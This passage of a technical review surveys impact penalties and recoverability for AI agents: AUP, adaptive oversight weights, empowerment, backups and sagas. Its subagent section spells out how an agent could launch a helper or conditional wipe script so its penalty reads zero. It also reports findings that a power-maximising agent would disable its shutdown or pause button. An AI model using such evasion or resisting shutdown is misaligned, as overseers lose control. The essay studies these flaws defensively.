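The most surprising result is that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate in Options. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, a designer might have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect it. The result supports the claim that many goals depend on the same things, but only for worlds with a few dozen states. In such a world, a random reward gives a different value to almost every position of the crate, whereas in a company's file system it might depend mostly on cache files.

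### SafeLife: larger and less predictable worlds

In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues moved their experiments to SafeLife, a set of games with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward by creating grey cells in marked places or by removing red ones. Green cells form fragile patterns that have no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

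Random rewards over raw observations would take far too long to learn in a world of this size, so the researchers trained the agent in stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and collected observations.
2. A neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
3. For the next million steps, a second network learned the attainable utility of that reward.
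4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty rises gradually because a heavy penalty at the start teaches the agent to do nothing. The full process took about 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for a plain agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The researchers also trained an agent with a simple state-change penalty, which subtracts reward for every cell that differs from its starting value. The table compares AUP and this simple penalty with the plain agent.

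| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the plain agent's | AUP's reward | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a static world (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | Higher than the plain agent's | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells in a static world (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells among more green patterns (append-still) | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
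| Create cells while others appear at random (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% of the plain agent's | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty counts changed cells, which works when nothing else moves. It did well in the static worlds largely because the side-effect score measured nearly the same thing. In the world where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. Comparing every file before and after a run has the same problem. It is informative on an idle test machine, but on a busy server most of the differences come from other people. The simple penalty also treats moving a crate as no better than wedging it in a corner, whereas the AUP agent could move crates around with little penalty.

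The 27.8% figure is probably optimistic. In separate runs on the same task, AUP with its standard settings caused just over half as many side effects as the plain agent and earned 98% as much reward. Results varied with the set of randomly generated levels, and the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, AUP still had fewer side effects than the plain agent.

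It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from preserving options. In the 2019 experiments, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well but four or eight did worse, which surprised the researchers. AUP also learned some tasks faster than the plain agent, and the researchers suspected that the penalty acted as an extra training signal. Because the auxiliary reward is based on a compressed observation, nobody can determine which options it protects. An operator could not tell the owner of a database, for example, whether the reward protects the customer records.

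The auxiliary goals could instead be tasks that people recognise. In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested this for a factory robot that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The designer keeps the value functions it learned and uses them as the auxiliary set when the robot gets a more ambitious job. The robot then incurs a penalty for anything that affects vases, cleanliness or the widget machines, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for each kind of accident. An office agent could keep the ability to rebuild the customer database, run the payroll and reissue last month's invoices.

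The penalty shapes the policy that training produces, but the agent can still cause serious damage during training.

### Replacing value functions with evaluators

AUP is awkward to apply directly to a language-model agent, which has no table of values for auxiliary goals such as rebuilding a database. An operator could estimate these values by running the agent on a copy of the system, once for each auxiliary goal after each possible action. With ten goals, five candidate actions and the no-op, each decision would require 60 runs.

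*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, replaces the value functions with scores from several evaluators, such as smaller language models. It also replaces the fixed λ with one that changes during use. At each step t:

1. The agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). The list always includes a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.
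2. Each evaluator i gives every proposed action a score qᵢ(s, a).
3. The penalty is Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜ Δ(s, a).
5. The system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the operator will accept, and η sets how quickly λ changes. The method needs no scale because λ adapts to whatever units the evaluators use. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles at one step in twenty.

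Overman and Bayati proved that over the first T steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is the weight above which the agent always chooses the baseline action. If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, a 5% target guarantees an average loss of at most 16% over 100 steps and 6.1% over 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but it has conditions:

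- The baseline action never causes a loss.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action other than the baseline receives a penalty above zero.
- The initial weight is no higher than λ̄ + η.
- The system observes each loss exactly and at once.

The last condition can be relaxed somewhat. If losses are discovered up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/T. For example, if an agent takes 1,000 steps before anyone notices a missing file, the bound over the first 10,000 steps grows by 10 percentage points.

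The second condition is harder to satisfy. If every evaluator gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the action's penalty is zero and no λ can stop it. A small difference in scores may not be enough in practice either. Let B be the largest utility advantage any action has over the baseline, and κ the smallest penalty for any harmful action. Then λ ≥ B/κ rules out every harmful action. With B = 5, λ = 2 is enough if κ = 2.5, but if κ = 0.1 the controller has to raise λ to 50, which it does only by observing losses.

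### What the tests of adaptive λ found

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
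|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets in both games. In the first, a 15% target did not reduce reward. In the second, oversight reduced reward by between 21% and 27%. The first condition was easy to meet in these games because the baseline was the action labeled with the fewest violations, and the same labels determined the loss. Sonnet 4.5, which also played the games, produced those labels. A company rarely has a comparable list of which actions will turn out to be harmful.

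In a separate adversarial test on coding tasks, weaker reviewers also kept the share of sabotaged code close to the chosen targets, though the agent solved fewer tasks.

A gridworld experiment compared the adaptive λ with ordinary AUP, which used a fixed λ of 0.2. The agent crossed a grid with eight species that were common in summer and rare in winter. Any step that harmed an animal counted as a violation. Both versions used true value functions for the penalty. The adaptive agent received a reward of 70 and the fixed agent 62, at nearly the same violation rates (22.9% and 22.5%). In a sample winter crossing, the fixed agent once waited 33 steps in a row, while the adaptive agent explored almost twice as many cells but did more harm (55 compared with 19).

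Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because each winter step puts fewer animals at risk. But it is a serious weakness when losses are irreversible. The controller permits losses up to the target, so after a long period without any, it lowers λ until the agent starts causing them again. Without a floor, λ can even fall below zero, which rewards the agent for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati use a floor of zero in their coding test, which prevents this reward, but λ can still fall until losses resume.

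The controller also raises λ only after damage has occurred. A 5% target is reasonable for misfiled documents, which someone can move back, but it would allow five wiped disks in every hundred steps. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits long-run rates better than rare catastrophes, and recommend separate checks on individual actions for such catastrophes. Operators could therefore reserve the adaptive λ for reversible and compensable actions.

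### Do evaluator scores still measure lost options?

In AUP, a large penalty means that the agent can now achieve much more or much less of some goal. In the evaluator version, it means that the evaluators rate the action very differently from the baseline. One penalty can be large when the other is small. Telling a lie may get a very low honesty score even though every file remains recoverable. Deleting an old backup to save money may seem honest, fair and harmless but remove the only way to undo a later mistake.

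The reason for penalizing gains also no longer applies. AUP penalizes them because an agent that resists shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A higher honesty score doesn't suggest that an agent is resisting shutdown, yet if the baseline scores 6 for honesty, an action that scores 9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 3. This did little harm in the games, where the baseline was already the least harmful action available. In an office, where the baseline might be to leave a customer's question unanswered, the same rule would penalize a helpful reply.

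Evaluators can still measure lost options if the operator asks them about recovery. One evaluator might estimate the probability that an administrator could restore this morning's customer table within an hour, and another the probability that the finance team could reverse today's payments by Friday. The penalty would be the total fall in these probabilities compared with the no-op, ignoring any gains. Testers could check the estimates by attempting the restorations on a copy of the system, which they cannot do with a score for fairness. Each question should name who would do the restoring because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, AUP protects the agent's own options, and an agent can keep all of those while its owner is locked out.

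## Whose ability to recover is preserved

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent could still do, but people usually care about what they, or others affected by the action, could still do. R_p(x; y) denotes the reachability of y from x when party p does the work with only its own access and knowledge, while the agent does nothing. Relative reachability uses R_agent. A recoverability score needs R_owner, R_administrator or R_customer, depending on who would have to make the repair.

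Krakovna and colleagues' argument from later tasks and the case for AUP in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* both assume that the same agent will be available for the next task and that people can still direct it. That may be true of a household robot, but it is a poor assumption for a software agent whose session ends in an hour or whose operator has just revoked its access because of a mistake.

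### Where the two come apart

Suppose only the agent in the disk example holds the credentials for the backup, while the owner can open the archive. After a deletion, the agent can restore the data in three steps, so the unreachability penalty based on R_agent is 0.271. The owner cannot restore it, so the penalty based on R_owner is 1. Archiving has a penalty of 0.10 either way. With λ = 1, the agent deletes if the penalty is based on R_agent (0.629 for deleting against 0.5 for archiving) and archives if it is based on R_owner (−0.1 for deleting against 0.5 for archiving).

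The agent's knowledge can distort the measure as much as its credentials can. An agent that has just read a configuration file can delete it and then rewrite it from the text in its context, so if reachability is measured for the agent, the deletion can be undone in one step. But if nobody else has the text, the last copy is lost when the operator closes the session.

An agent can also preserve all of its own options while taking away someone else's. Suppose it is using a colleague's draft as a source and locks the folder so that the colleague cannot delete the draft. The agent can still reach every state it could reach before, including the one without the draft, so undiscounted relative reachability gives the lock a penalty of zero, even though the colleague can no longer delete their own work.

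The opposite error also occurs. An agent that moves a backup into a vault only administrators can open incurs a large penalty because it can no longer reach many states itself, even though such a vault is often the safest place for a backup.

### The subagent objection

Measuring only the agent's abilities leaves out whatever its helpers do. In forum posts in early 2020, which followed *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could use this gap to escape its penalty. The example is a gridworld where the task reward comes from pressing a blue button and the only auxiliary reward comes from pressing a red one. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the escape works like this:

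1. The agent assembles a helper from parts within reach. At every stage it could still get to the red button as quickly as after a no-op, so building brings no penalty.
2. Before switching the helper on, the agent gives it a condition. If the agent heads for the red button on the next turn, the helper holds back or dismantles itself. Otherwise the helper pursues the task without limits.
3. The agent switches the helper on. Attainable utility assumes that the agent will now pursue the auxiliary reward, and in that imagined case the helper stays out of the way. Therefore Q(s, switch on) = Q(s, ∅), and the penalty is zero.
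4. The agent does nothing from then on. A no-op always has a penalty of zero, whatever the helper is doing.

A disk agent could do the same by launching a script that wipes the data and the backup unless the agent begins a restoration. Launching it leaves the agent's attainable utility for live data at 10, because an agent pursuing live data would begin a restoration and stop the script. By the next step, the wipe will happen even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes it.

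Inaction rollouts block this version, as Armstrong acknowledges. They simulate an agent that does nothing after launching the script, which is what the agent really does, so the wipe appears in the simulation. Counting the inaction baseline from the start of the task also helps, but how much depends on whether the penalty counts losses or gains:

| Change that the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline from the start |
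|---|---|---|
| Losses of the agent's ability | Helper escapes | Helper does not escape |
| Gains in the agent's ability | Helper escapes | Helper mostly escapes |

In one of Armstrong's layouts, a strong penalty on gains in power forces the agent to take a 28-turn detour to the blue button. A helper can go directly in 9 turns, because its closeness to the red button does not make the agent more powerful. Building the helper therefore saves time if it takes fewer than 19 turns. It is harder to use a helper to avoid a penalty on losses. If the helper wipes the disk, the agent can no longer reach the states in which the data exists, so the penalty still applies.

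This favours relative reachability over AUP and supports a recoverability score that counts losses from the start of the task. But a helper can still satisfy such a score by promising to restore the data whenever the agent orders it to, because the agent's measured ability to recover the data then stays the same. The agent never gives the order, and the owner cannot give it.

### Replies and repairs

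Alex Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure of its power differ from its real power, but considered this a design flaw that further work might fix. Turner's main fix was to replace the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward and penalize only increases in the agent's ability to obtain it. An agent that restricted its own abilities to keep this measure low would also do worse at its task, so it should no longer benefit from restricting itself.

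Armstrong found a way around the repair. Suppose the agent programs a helper to delay the agent by one turn if it finishes the helper on schedule, but not if it pauses for a turn first. Both choices then have the same expected reward, so comparing finishing with a no-op shows no gain. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP whenever it can restrict its own future actions. The repair is also unsuitable for preserving recoverability, because it is meant to stop an agent from gaining power. It would not penalize wiping a disk unless the wipe made the agent better at its task.

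Another possibility is to add the helper's abilities to the agent's, but the designer then has to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the blue button. A boulder has no policy, so it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve if it pursued the red button. Identifying helpers is partly easier in software, because an operator can log every process an agent starts and every credential it passes on. But the log would not determine whether the agent has a helper when its email persuades a colleague to delete something.

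R_owner avoids much of this difficulty because it measures whether the owner can restore the data, regardless of whether the agent, a script or a physical accident destroyed it. The system still has to predict the loss before the agent acts.

### Nayebi's ordering

Nayebi treats creating a helper as an explicit action and requires every helper to inherit its parent's five values, in the priority order described earlier. AUP supplies the low-impact term among those values.

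The off-switch term measures a person's ability to shut the system down. Its auxiliary reward is 1 in states where a person's request would shut it down and 0 elsewhere. Nayebi leaves the choice of auxiliary rewards open, so an operator could add similar tests to the low-impact term, such as whether an administrator could restore the customer table.

The weights have to keep the task from outbidding the low-impact term. If the task reward lies between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest impact the design has to prevent, the condition is

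α₄ > (2B / c) α₅

where α₄ is the weight on low impact and α₅ the weight on the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, low impact needs more than 20 times the task's weight.

Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an agent's best policy in a single exchange with a person is always to wait for approval, leave the off switch working, tell the truth and minimize its impact. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval −1, so the agent asks every time, which would demand a lot of attention from people. The proof that people benefit assumes that they refuse whenever shutting down would be better. The deference term does not protect a customer who isn't the one giving approval.

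The guarantee for longer runs covers few realistic agents. It requires the margin protecting low impact, which is at most α₄, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The four safety weights alone add up to more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, and an agent with a γ that low barely plans ahead. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever break the rules, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. The ordering is a sensible design, but these proofs do not establish that a tool-using agent will keep to it over hundreds of steps.

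### Adding other agents' future value

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for what others can achieve after it has finished. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, contrast this with penalties based only on the agent's own future abilities. When the agent reaches a final state s′, it receives

α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's task reward, and each V is a guess at how much value others could obtain from s′. P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's future, respectively.

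The experiments used a gridworld with one key to a factory that two agents both needed. In one version the agents worked at the same time, and the acting agent received a share α₂ of the other agent's reward as it went along. With α₁ = 1, its behaviour changed at two values of α₂:

| α₂ | What the acting agent does | Its reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
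| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key leaves the acting agent worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 90, so any α₂ above 1/90 is enough for the agent to return it. Measuring only the agent's own ability to fetch the key would not have revealed the problem. Many losses of recoverability are like this, because leaving a copy where the owner can find it often takes one more step.

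The same reward also encourages the agent to help others, and at high values of α₂ the agent makes large sacrifices to do so. For recoverability, a better version replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for making them better off. The drawback is that using the starting state as a baseline gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

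Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to obtain realistic guesses about other people's value. They also warn that rewards for different people may be on very different scales, and that an agent expecting a bad final score may have a reason never to finish. A list of recovery goals would make the guessing easier, since it is easier to estimate whether the owner can restore a particular table within an hour than to estimate everything the owner might value.

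### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control someone has without assuming anything about their goals. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between their actions and the state some number of steps later. Mutual information is how much knowing the actions reveals about that state. If a person has four commands that reliably lead to four different states, their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an agent changes the system so that all four commands lead to the same state, their empowerment falls to 0.

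Krakovna and colleagues considered empowerment as a side-effect measure and rejected it for two reasons. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would avoid irreversible damage, but it would also interfere with other people's irreversible actions to keep its control. Penalising a fall in empowerment instead would miss the substitutions described earlier, because empowerment measures only the amount of control. Measuring people's empowerment would miss them too. If an administrator lost the ability to restore the payroll and gained the ability to restore an old lunch menu, their measured empowerment would be unchanged.

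Empowerment has been more useful for assistance. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained agents to increase a human's empowerment and tried this approach with real users. The method could not beat an assistant that knew the user's goal, but it offers a way to help when the goal is hard to infer.

Helping one person may take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put an assistant, its user and a bystander in randomly generated 5 × 5 gridworlds with movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment over the whole run with the trained assistant than with one acting at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

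| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise.

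These percentages include both harm and failures to help. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. That counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this one did not disempower the bystander.

The experiments also used "effective" empowerment, which depends on what people do rather than the most they could do. This measure would not include an owner's ability to restore things if the owner never restored anything, so it is a poor measure of recoverability.

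### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give the agent no task reward at all. Its only objective is to increase people's power to reach many possible goals. For person h in state s, they define power as

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V_h(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over possible goals g, and V_h(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach g, allowing for their mistakes and for what the agent and other people are likely to do. With ζ = 2, reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a person log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. This is useful for a recoverability score because a backup that works half the time should count for less than one that always works.

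To combine the measure across people, let X_h be the sum inside the logarithm for person h. The agent's reward falls as Σ 1/X_h rises, which protects people who have few options. If two people each have two certain options, Σ 1/X_h is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking one option from the first person raises that person's term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 and the reward falls, no matter how many options the second person gains.

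Heitzig and Potham derive that such an agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, especially when an action is irreversible. In one minimal model where people make errors 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys. They also trained an agent in a small gridworld with one human behind a locked door. In all five runs, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside without being told the human's goal. This result is encouraging, but an experiment with only one human cannot show how the measure handles conflicts between people.

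The main weakness is that V_h includes the agent's help. An agent that alone holds the restore credentials could still give its owner a high score by being willing to restore on request. Such an agent also has a reason to stay on. Heitzig and Potham find that it would generally disable a button that destroys it, unless it expects people to press the button very rarely, and that it might even disable its pause button if it considers itself very empowering. It might also give people false beliefs about one another, or shift power between them, when doing so raises the total.

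One proposal is to make the agent assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or against people's power. A recoverability score can go further by calculating what people could do with the agent switched off, as R_owner does. The score should also use human power only to measure losses, because an agent that maximises human power has a reason to rearrange things nobody asked it to touch.

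### When people need different things

A designer who measures people's abilities must decide whose abilities count. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, the acting agent cares strongly about the owner of a garden, so it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence that protects the garden but makes a third agent take a longer route. In another, several agents want to play with a doll that the acting agent can put down anywhere. If the acting agent maximises average value, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it maximises the worst case, it moves the doll closer to the agent furthest away. If it is penalised only for losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one agent.

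Adding people's abilities together does not settle such conflicts. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and acknowledge that their method does not determine the right weights.

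Erasure is the hardest case for a recoverability score, because keeping a record restorable for one person can prevent another from getting rid of it. Suppose a company has 1,000 options that depend on its records, including restoring a particular customer's file. If the agent secretly keeps a copy whatever the customer asks, the company has 1,000 options and the customer has one, so Heitzig and Potham's sum, where lower is better, is 1/1,000 + 1 = 1.001. If the agent honours erasure requests, the company can count on only 999 options, but the customer has two, to keep the file or have it erased. The sum falls to about 0.501, so honouring the request scores much better.

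That seems right for a customer's personal data. But the same calculation would favour an employee who wants to erase evidence of their own fraud, because it counts options regardless of who is entitled to them. People have to decide who is entitled to which options before the agent acts. Each recovery goal should therefore name who must be able to restore the data and whose valid request ends that ability. Such a request then triggers the exemption for erasure described earlier.

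## Backups, rollback windows and compensating actions

Unlike the penalties covered so far, operational practices such as backups do not depend on predicting what each action will destroy. They work the same way whether an employee, a script or an agent makes the mistake. *Post mortem* (2025) describes how staff at the messaging network Matrix.org accidentally deleted the files of their main database while clearing up after a failed restoration. They had already emptied the second database, so they had to restore from a backup at another site.

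Organisations usually combine several measures:

- A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database as it stood at one moment.
- Point-in-time recovery keeps a snapshot and a log of every later change. To recover the data as it stood at 14:05, the system loads the snapshot and replays the log up to 14:05.
- Soft deletion hides the data at once but erases it only when a rollback window ends.
- Unalterable backups sit in storage that blocks any change or deletion before a set date, even by an administrator.
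- Separate credentials ensure that a login with the power to delete the live data cannot also delete its backups.
- Staged execution holds a change back until someone has reviewed it.

Restoring data can also destroy backups. Railway, a cloud company that hosts databases, keeps snapshots of a customer's volume (a virtual disk). According to Railway's *Postgres backups restores*, restoring a snapshot keeps the current volume and waits for the customer's approval, but it removes every backup newer than that snapshot. Point-in-time recovery is safer in this respect because it puts the restored data in a new service beside the old one, according to Railway's *Point in time recovery*. An agent's restorations should therefore get a recoverability score too.

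### How much to lose and how long to wait

Organisations set two recovery targets. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent work they are willing to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to wait before the service works again.

If a company backs up its database every midnight and an agent wipes it at 18:00, the company loses 18 hours of work. Nightly backups can meet a recovery point objective of 24 hours, but not one hour. Restoring a 2-terabyte database at 100 megabytes a second takes about 5.6 hours, which misses a recovery time objective of four hours.

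These targets cover two parts of recoverability: how fully and how quickly someone can restore the data. Hours are a better unit than the steps that relative reachability counts. But neither target covers how likely the restoration is to work.

The calculation above assumes that someone notices the wipe immediately. If the agent instead corrupts some records and nobody notices for five days, the last five nightly backups contain the corruption too. Rolling the whole database back to a clean copy then discards about five and a half days of everyone's work on average. Restoring only the damaged records avoids this loss, but someone first has to identify them.

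### Noticing the damage in time

A rollback window helps only if someone discovers the damage before it closes. Suppose the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days, meaning that undiscovered damage is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however long it has already gone unnoticed. A window of w days then catches a share of cases equal to

1 − e^(−w/m)

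With an average delay of 5 days, a 7-day window catches 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75%, of cases, and a 30-day window catches about 99.8%. The next table adds a 48-hour window and two other assumptions about the delay. In the last column, people notice 90% of cases after an average of one day and the other 10% after an average of 41 days, so the overall average is still 5 days.

| Rollback window | Average delay 5 days | Average delay 2.5 days | Average 5 days, but a tenth of cases take much longer |
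|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33% | 55% | 78% |
| 7 days | 75% | 94% | 91% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula depends only on the ratio of w to m, so halving the time it takes to notice damage helps as much as doubling the window. The last column shows the risk of relying on the average, since a 30-day window misses about one case in 400 in the first column but one in 20 in the last.

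The last column is probably more realistic. People notice within minutes that a live database is gone, but they may not notice a missing backup until they need it. Losing a recovery layer is therefore the kind of damage people are least likely to notice before the rollback window closes.

The window can also change what a penalized agent should do. In the disk example, the reachability of LIVE after a deletion was 0.729, assuming the backup would still be there. If the backup expires after 7 days and the owner takes 5 days on average to notice, reachability falls to 0.729 × 0.753 ≈ 0.549. With λ = 1, deleting is then worth 0.9 − 0.451 = 0.449, less than the 0.5 for archiving, so the agent archives. With a 30-day window, deleting is worth about 0.627 and the agent deletes. The agent's choice switches at a window of just under nine days. An agent can make this calculation only if its operator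 tells it how long the window is and how quickly people tend to notice damage.

### Transactions and sagas

A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. Until the transaction commits, making its changes final, the database can cancel it and restore the earlier state exactly. This works well for short operations inside one database, but not for booking a trip with an airline, two hotels and a railway, because none of them will lock its records while the others decide.

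Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem devised the saga for long tasks of this kind in 1987. A saga splits the task into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which commits separately and has a compensating step, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. If step j fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything already done, newest first:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to language-model agents that book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The steps are the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. If no room is available in Cologne, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and replans the affected part of the trip.

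These cancellations make the bookings compensable rather than reversible, since the airline may keep a fee. The rollback window also depends on each provider's deadline. If the Berlin hotel stops accepting cancellations two days before arrival, the traveller's window closes then, whatever software the agent uses. SagaLLM therefore records confirmation numbers, cancellation policies, deadlines and dependencies between bookings outside the language model.

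Chang and Geng found that models lose track of which steps have been completed. In one of their planning tests, a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 pm, while a driver was bringing guests back from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already reached it at 12:40. An agent needs a record of completed steps to determine which ones to compensate, so an external log is a sensible precaution. But the tests covered schedules rather than real bookings, and Chang and Geng don't report how often compensation succeeds.

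*POLAR* tests a guard adapted from SagaLLM's register of compensating actions. Six models handled customer requests about airlines, retail and telecoms. The guard raised the average task reward in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the seven were weaker models handling airline requests, such as Qwen3-8B, whose reward rose from 0.351 to 0.440. The reward for the best model on airline requests, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.572. These rewards don't measure how much harm the guard prevented, so they show its effect on task performance more clearly than its benefit.

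### An agent that undoes its own repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, used transactions for agents that repair failing cloud services. Their system, a joint project of the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a bad repair. It measures how badly the service is doing with a weighted sum:

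severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

If the whole service is down, its severity is infinite. Each attempted repair is a transaction:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may change anything.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the newest.

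Moving work off a faulty machine might raise severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the changes stay. If installing a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, the undo agent reverses the installation and returns severity to 15. Between transactions, severity therefore never exceeds its starting value.

This guarantee requires a perfect undo. STRATUS permits an action only if it has a matching undo, and it replaces some destructive commands with recoverable ones. When the repair agent tries to delete a file, for instance, the system moves it to a backup volume.

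Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, all using the language model GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retrying achieved little without the undo, because each failed repair left the service harder to fix. The sample of 13 problems is small, but the difference between three and nine is large. It shows that preserving recoverability can improve task success as well as limit damage. STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems on a second benchmark. That result is less impressive than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected component, whereas real faults often persist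 after a restart.

The severity measure does not count lost data. Deleting an old backup sets off no alert and breaches no service agreement, so step 3 would not reverse it. Only the rule that every action needs an undo would prevent the deletion. The undo runs only if severity is higher when the transaction ends, so it cannot repair damage discovered a week later. The guarantee also holds only if nobody else is changing the system. Otherwise the undo could erase their work, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after a second writer had edited it.

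If a rollback resets the agent's transcript along with the outside world, the agent may repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but drops claims about the current state, which the rollback has made false. The system returns to the latest saved point before the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. On three benchmarks of long tasks, it raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points. The method needs a saved copy of the environment before every action, which is harder to arrange in a company than in a benchmark.

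### When later work depends on the mistake

Restoring one part of a task can leave the rest inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, picks one and sends invitations. It then discovers that the calendar data was out of date. The software can restore the first step and rerun it, but the three people already have invitations for a time that may not be among the new proposals.

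DART is a system that decides whether such a local restoration is still valid. It allows one only if all these conditions hold:

- The system can tell exactly which part of the task failed.
- It has a saved point that belongs to that part.
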